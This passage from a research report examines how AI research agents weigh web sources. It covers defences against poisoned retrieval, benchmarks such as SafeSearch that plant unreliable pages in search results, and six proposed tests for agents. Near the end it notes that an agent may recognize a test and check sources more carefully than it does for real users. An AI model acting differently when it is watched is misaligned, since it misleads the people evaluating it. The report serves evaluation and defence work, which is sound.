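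The guarantee weakens as the number of false passages grows and disappears when they make up half of the ten. This limits its value in a data void, where planted pages may be the only ones available. Later methods have similar limits. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favor of pages that rank higher in the search results. Its main guarantee applies if at most a fifth of the pages are false. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for pages that produce unusual patterns inside a model, but it still assumes that most pages are honest.

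These methods also count pages, not original sources. If the heat pump manufacturer's figure were wrong and the institute had reported a lower one, the six copies would outvote the institute's two pages. Keeping one page per group would fix this but leave a tie. Voting therefore suits simple facts that many independent sources report, and the agent still has to ask which source had better access.

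Pages can also mislead without stating anything false. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) warns that accurate documents which all favor one side can get past filters that look for outliers. Some questions need facts from several pages, such as a pump's output from one and the heat a house needs from another. An agent would have to split such a question before using RobustRAG, which the researchers tested only on questions that one passage can answer.

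The method requires ten answers, but each call reads only one passage. In the researchers' tests, it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the ordinary method.

### Should an agent keep to approved sites?

A much simpler policy is to let the agent use only a list of approved sites. This takes little work and is easy to audit, and it would have kept out both the $14 posts about PedoSAT and the false restaurant comments on Reddit. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found some support for a milder version. When they adjusted the ranking of 120 health documents by source type, the share of suitable documents in the top five rose from 48 to 72 percent. But labels in their collection identified the less credible sources, and people who run fake newspapers try to prevent that identification.

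In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the policy on the real web. They collected 611 claims on which Google's top results disagreed and asked three models whether each claim was true. In one version of the test, they removed pages from sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates poorly. In another, they kept every page and added a description of each source's record.

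| Model | Accuracy with no source information | With poorly rated sites removed | With source descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 71.4% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Mistral | 77.6% | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Removing sites made almost no difference, while describing them helped a little. Ge and colleagues note that removing a source can also remove evidence a model needs to recognize a false claim. All the effects are small. Most of the claims were false, so always answering "false" would have scored 79.5 percent. A list of approved sites would be stricter than the removal tested here, because it would exclude every site that nobody has rated.

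Source descriptions may help in other settings too. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, found them useful to both people and models. But in a small test by Ge and colleagues, they made little difference to four researchers' accuracy, which was about 49 percent without descriptions, 50 percent with ones from Media Bias/Fact Check, and 48 percent when automatically written ones were added.

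A list of approved sites doesn't solve the problem of copying, either. Metales and colleagues examined 150 pairs of matching articles from different news sites and attributed 52 to a shared agency story and 40 to a shared owner. An agent could find the same mistake on five approved sites and count them as five independent sources. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks, warns that approved sites may also be easy for outsiders to write on.

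Lists are also unfair to small, new and non-English publishers, which can make the agent's answers worse. In the heat pump case, a list of well-known English-language outlets would include the national newspaper that copied the press release but exclude the Finnish institute that tested the pump, so the agent would lose its best evidence.

The nine-step procedure treats such publishers better, because an unknown site can earn full weight if its claim leads to a good original source. It still isn't completely fair, because an unfamiliar publisher takes more work to check and an agent in a hurry may skip it. Schlichtkrull warns that fact-checking data can also carry human biases, and cites a study in which journalists found claims from men more credible than claims from women. A missing record is also weaker evidence where fewer records are online, so an agent should not expect a village clinic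 to have as many online records as a city hospital. It should search in the local language before concluding that nothing exists.

Lists of approved sources make more sense as a limit on what an agent may do than on what it may read. A developer could require an approved source before an agent states a drug dose or sends a payment, but still let the agent read a nurse's blog that leads it to the right study.

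## How can an agent's source judgement be tested?

A developer who builds the nine steps into an agent needs to test whether it now judges sources better. Existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) each measure part of this. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that none of them checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

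### What existing benchmarks measure

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded the pages AI systems cite. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to real search results and counted how often agents gave the unsafe answer the page promoted. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, which tests whether models can judge political claims after reading Reddit posts about them.

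| Benchmark | Size | Score | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SourceBench | 100 queries, 12 systems, 3,996 cited pages | Eight grades per page, combined on a 100-point scale | GPT-5 came first with 89.1 and the search tool Tavily last with 78.3 |
| SafeSearch | 300 tasks, 17 models, three agent designs | Share of answers with the unsafe result | 4.6% to 90.5%, depending on model and design |
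| RAGuard | 2,648 claims, 16,331 posts, eight models | Share of claims correctly judged true or false | All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none |

SourceBench grades each page separately, so five copies of one press release could get five good grades. Its top grade for accuracy goes to pages that cite sources, preferably primary ones, and a page at the end of a laundering chain might qualify. SourceBench also doesn't grade the answer, so an agent that misreads an excellent page could still score well. Ten of the twelve systems scored between 78 and 82, too close together for their order to mean much. One of the SourceBench researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

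SafeSearch is closer to what a research agent does. Its unreliable page appears only in the first search, so the agent can find better evidence later. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 74 percent of runs when it could choose how many searches to make, up to nine, and in 37 percent when it had to make all nine. But the benchmark has no matching set of pages that are surprising but true, so an agent that ignored every search result would get a perfect safety score. The researchers also scored helpfulness, but this measures how useful an answer seems, not whether it is right. For agents that chose their own searches, average helpfulness was slightly higher with the unreliable page (92.2) than without it (91.4).

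RAGuard tests models on claims by US presidential candidates, using real posts about those claims. All eight models fell below 50 percent accuracy when given only misleading posts, which is worse than guessing. Some of that drop comes from the design, because the researchers labeled a post misleading if GPT-4 misjudged the claim after reading it. Every post also came from Reddit, so the benchmark can't test whether a model weighs a forum differently from an official record.

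Shah and Ozgur use invented worlds, which rule out answers from memory. Zhu and colleagues insert documents, varying a document's institution and style while keeping its false claim the same. Neither design varies whether pages that agree have separate sources.

### Three scores and their margins of error

The tests proposed below mostly use three scores. The first is the adoption rate for planted falsehoods. The second is acceptance of true controls, the share of answers that endorse a true claim the agent could have confirmed. The third is the gap between these two, which a developer should report because an agent that accepts every claim and an agent that rejects every claim both have a gap of zero.

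The Brier score uses the probability that the agent states for each claim:

> Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

Suppose an agent sees 200 false claims and 200 true ones. It endorses 60 of the false claims and 150 of the true ones, so it is right about 290 claims and wrong about 110. If it states 80 percent for every claim it endorses and 20 percent for the rest, its Brier score is

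> (290 × 0.2² + 110 × 0.8²) / 400 = 0.205

| Agent | Adoption rate | True controls accepted | Gap | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everything, stating 5% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0.45 |
| Endorses nothing, stating 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| The agent above, stating 80% or 20% | 30% | 75% | 45 points | 0.205 |
| The same verdicts, stating 95% or 5% | 30% | 75% | 45 points | 0.25 |

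The last two agents make the same mistakes, but the last one is so overconfident that its probabilities are no better than always saying 50 percent.

Any rate from a limited number of tasks is uncertain. For a rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is about

> 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate near 50 percent on 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Halving it would take 800 tasks. Running 20 tasks ten times each gives a less precise estimate than running 200 different tasks, because repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Counting those runs as independent results is the same mistake as counting copies of one source as independent sources.

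The formula also gives a margin of zero if an agent has no failures in the test, which understates the uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Shah and Ozgur used, works better here. For no failures in 200 tasks, it runs from 0 to about 2 percent.

The six tests that follow are proposals, and nobody has run them in this form. In each one, the agent works with a closed set of pages about an invented subject and states a probability with its answer.

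### Proposed test 1: change only the byline, label or style

The agent sees one of several versions of a page, all with the same facts. One version has a human byline, one is labelled as AI-written, and one has neither. Other versions present the facts as a research paper, a news article or a forum post of about the same length.

The right response depends on the evidence behind the page. If the page links to an official table that the agent can open, the agent's stated probability should be the same for every version of the page. The score is the average change in that probability, which should ideally be zero. If the page is a firsthand account of bedbugs in a hotel and nothing else supports it, an AI label should lower the probability, and the score is the share of cases in which it does.

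A label can also affect trust in unlabeled material. In a study cited by *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated images made people more skeptical of true claims shown with those images and more willing to believe false claims shown with human-made images. A developer should therefore check whether a label on one page changes the agent's trust in the page next to it.

If an agent ignores a cue that matters, the developer needs to know whether it failed to notice the cue or noticed it but didn't use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested for each failure separately. They gave 13 models two conflicting sources with different track records, then swapped the records. In separate sessions, they asked the models which source had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B answered correctly 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on which source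 it sided with. GPT-6 Sol always answered correctly and always sided with the source that had the better record.

### Proposed test 2: keep the number of pages and change the number of sources

A test can give the agent five pages that agree on a claim. In one version, each page reports its own measurement, and in the other, four pages copy the first. The instructions give the starting probability and the error rates, so the developer can calculate the correct probability for each version. With the numbers used earlier (a starting probability of 20 percent and a likelihood ratio of 4 for each independent page), a good agent's estimate is 99.6 percent for the independent pages and 50 percent for the copies.

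The score compares the two answers in log-odds, because each independent page then adds the same amount:

> log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each page with a ratio of 4 adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds, so four extra independent pages should shift the answer by 5.55. If an agent gives 95 percent for the independent pages and 90 percent for the copies, its shift is 2.94 − 2.20, or about 0.75, which is 13 percent of the calculated shift. The developer should also compare each answer with the calculated one, since an agent could get the difference right with both probabilities too high. Stated probabilities need a cap, perhaps 99.9 percent, because the log-odds of certainty are infinite.

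Partly dependent sources belong in the test too. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution. If each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, then *k* sources are worth

> k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

In their own experiment, the researchers gave models six reports from two sources and varied how closely the errors within each source were related. They told the models to count each source only once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the exact probability because they ignored useful reports. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers also got worse in that condition, but they improved when the reports within a source always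 agreed. A test that rewarded models for following the instruction would have missed these changes in accuracy, so the score should be based on the probability the model states.

Tests should also vary the outlet names on the copies separately from the number of copies. Metales and colleagues found that phi4 accepted 21 percent of lies about invented people after one report, 62 percent after three copies from one outlet, and 90 percent after three copies from three outlets.

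Asking an agent whether two pages share a source can't replace this test. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified two reports as coming from the same medical trial in ten out of ten calls. It still marked the later report as independent confirmation in four out of five calls.

### Proposed test 3: find the original source

The agent receives a set of pages that form a loop like the one about the footbridge, along with their earlier versions, and has to find where the date came from. It should identify the volunteer's first edit and report that the edit gave no source. In other test cases, the chain should lead to a real record, such as the minutes of a council meeting, or stop at a dead link. Otherwise an agent could score well by always answering that there is no source.

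One score is the share of citation chains that the agent traces to the right page. Another is the share of final answers that present the claim with the right strength. Both are necessary because an agent can have the whole chain and still not use it in its answer. When Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a complete map of which page cited which, the model still called 22 of 30 weak claims established.

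A harder version of this test would remove some of the links and leave only shared wording or an oddly precise number, as on much of the real web.

### Proposed test 4: pair each falsehood with an equally surprising truth

Suppose one page claims that the mayor of an invented town is 19, and another claims that the town has banned bicycles. The town's official records confirm the mayor's age and contradict the bicycle ban. In a second version of the town, the records do the reverse. Since each claim is true in one version and false in the other, any difference in how surprising the claims are cancels out across the two versions. A good agent checks the records and accepts only the claim they support. Its score is the share of true claims it accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts.

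Each pair needs the official records because, without evidence to separate its two claims, it measures only how readily the agent believes things. Metales and colleagues found that models accepted truths and lies about invented people at nearly the same rates, as one would expect when both came with the same kind of reports.

Without the paired weak claims, a test can make a gullible agent look good. In the experiment by Jiao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both accepted all 96 well-supported claims. But GPT-4o-mini also accepted nearly all the weak ones, so the gap between its two acceptance rates was only 3 points, compared with 71 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

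Whether a claim has been copied should also not reveal whether it is true. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) includes true claims with copies and false claims with independent restatements, as well as the more usual combinations. If only false claims had copies, an agent could pass by rejecting every copied claim.

### Proposed test 5: supply one weak source

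An anonymous forum post says that a bakery opened in 1962, and the agent finds no other source for the date. An answer earns one point if it gives the date, explains that the only source is an anonymous post, and assigns the date a modest probability. A vague warning earns half a point. Leaving the date out also earns only half a point, because the user might have found it useful. Stating the date as a fact earns nothing.

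In the control version, the date comes from an official trade register, and the agent earns the full point only by stating it without a warning. An agent therefore can't get full marks by attaching a warning to every sentence. The Brier score also tests the probabilities the agent states. If the developer makes 60 percent of such forum posts true, an agent that has seen enough of them should give each one about a 60 percent chance of being true.

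A test must let the agent remain undecided, because a forced choice can make it look far more gullible. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between "true" and "false", it accepted 64 percent of invented claims after one report. When Metales and colleagues also let it answer "unsure", it accepted 11 percent.

### Proposed test 6: vary the provenance record

The agent receives a PDF of the water utility's lead results under one of four test conditions. It estimates the probability that the utility published this exact file and, separately, the probability that the reported lead level is correct.

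| Condition | Did the utility publish this file? | Is the lead figure correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid record signed by the utility | Almost certainly | As likely as for anything the utility publishes |
| No record | Little change, unless the utility normally signs its files | Little change, with the same exception |
| Record that doesn't match the file | Less likely, so the agent should look for the official copy | Depends on the official copy |
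| No record, but the text says "verified by C2PA" | Same as with no record | Same as with no record |

The two questions separate a file's history from the truth of its content, a distinction made by Golaszewski and colleagues. The last condition tests whether the agent mistakes a sentence about a record for the record itself.

The score is the distance in log-odds between the agent's answers and the calculated ones. The developer has to tell the agent what share of genuine files reach it with a record. If impostors can't sign, a missing record should shift the first answer by only −0.02 when that share is 2 percent, but by about −3 when it is 95 percent.

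*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) recommends separating contradictory information about a source from information that is misleading but consistent. A program can detect a contradiction, such as a record for a different file. But the agent has to notice that a valid signature from "Milbrook Water Services" is misleading when the real utility is called Milbrook Water.

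### Remembered answers

An agent may pass a test because it already knows the answer. RAGuard's claims come from PolitiFact, a public fact-checking site, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 74.5 percent of them correctly before it read any posts. Tests about invented subjects prevent this until a developer publishes the tasks. Later models may then train on them, and an agent with web access may find the answers by searching. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines how such searches inflate scores on public benchmarks.

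A developer can generate new worlds for each round of testing and keep the answers offline. The developer can also first ask every question several times without providing any pages, as Shah and Ozgur did, and drop those that a model gets right at least half the time.

Invented subjects also remove knowledge that an agent ought to use, such as a real newspaper's track record. Test designers can replace some of this knowledge by giving each invented publisher a history of correct and incorrect reports.

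### Model judges

Many benchmarks use a language model to decide whether a report endorsed a claim. If the judge is wrong about 5 percent of answers in each direction, an agent with a true adoption rate of *p* will have a measured rate of

> 0.05 + 0.9p

Judging errors matter most when comparing the best agents. If a judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, whether or not the agent adopted a falsehood, an agent that never adopts one appears to do so 5 percent of the time. A true rate of 50 percent is still measured as 50 percent. The SafeSearch judge agreed with people more than 95 percent of the time, which is good enough to distinguish an adoption rate of 90 percent from one of 5 percent, but not 3 percent from 1 percent.

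The judge should also be a model with no other part in the test. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to write the false documents, run some of the agents and judge the reports. They checked its verdicts against people's, but using an outside judge, as Shah and Ozgur did, removes the risk that a model's other roles in the test bias its verdicts. Tests 2 and 6 need no judge because the agent answers with numbers. In test 3, a program can check whether the agent named the right page.

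### Agents that recognize a test

Jiao and colleagues gave their invented pages addresses ending in ".example", which nobody can register for a real website. In 13 of the 96 scenarios with good sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the claim and mentioned those addresses. Its caution was reasonable, but it made the model look worse at recognizing good evidence. With a more neutral prompt, the model accepted 94 of the 96 claims.

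An agent that recognizes a test could also score higher if it checks sources more carefully than it does when working for a user. A developer can measure this effect by running the same tasks with placeholder addresses and with realistic ones. Realistic addresses are safe as long as the pages stay in a closed collection. Mixing test questions with ordinary ones should also make the test harder to recognize.

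### Planting test pages on the live web

SafeSearch, like Zhu and colleagues, inserted its test pages into search results privately so that no real user would see them. This method measures how an agent reacts to such a page once it reaches the agent. SafeSearch warns that its rates are not estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary use, which also depends on how often such pages turn up.

Measuring that directly requires a live test, which is hard to undo. Doubao kept citing test articles after the researchers had deleted them, and the bixonimania hoax ended up in a journal. Developers should therefore use private insertion whenever they can answer their question with it. If they need to publish, they should invent a harmless subject that involves no real people or companies and has nothing to do with health, money or elections. Afterward, they should replace each page with a notice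 that the claim was false instead of deleting it.
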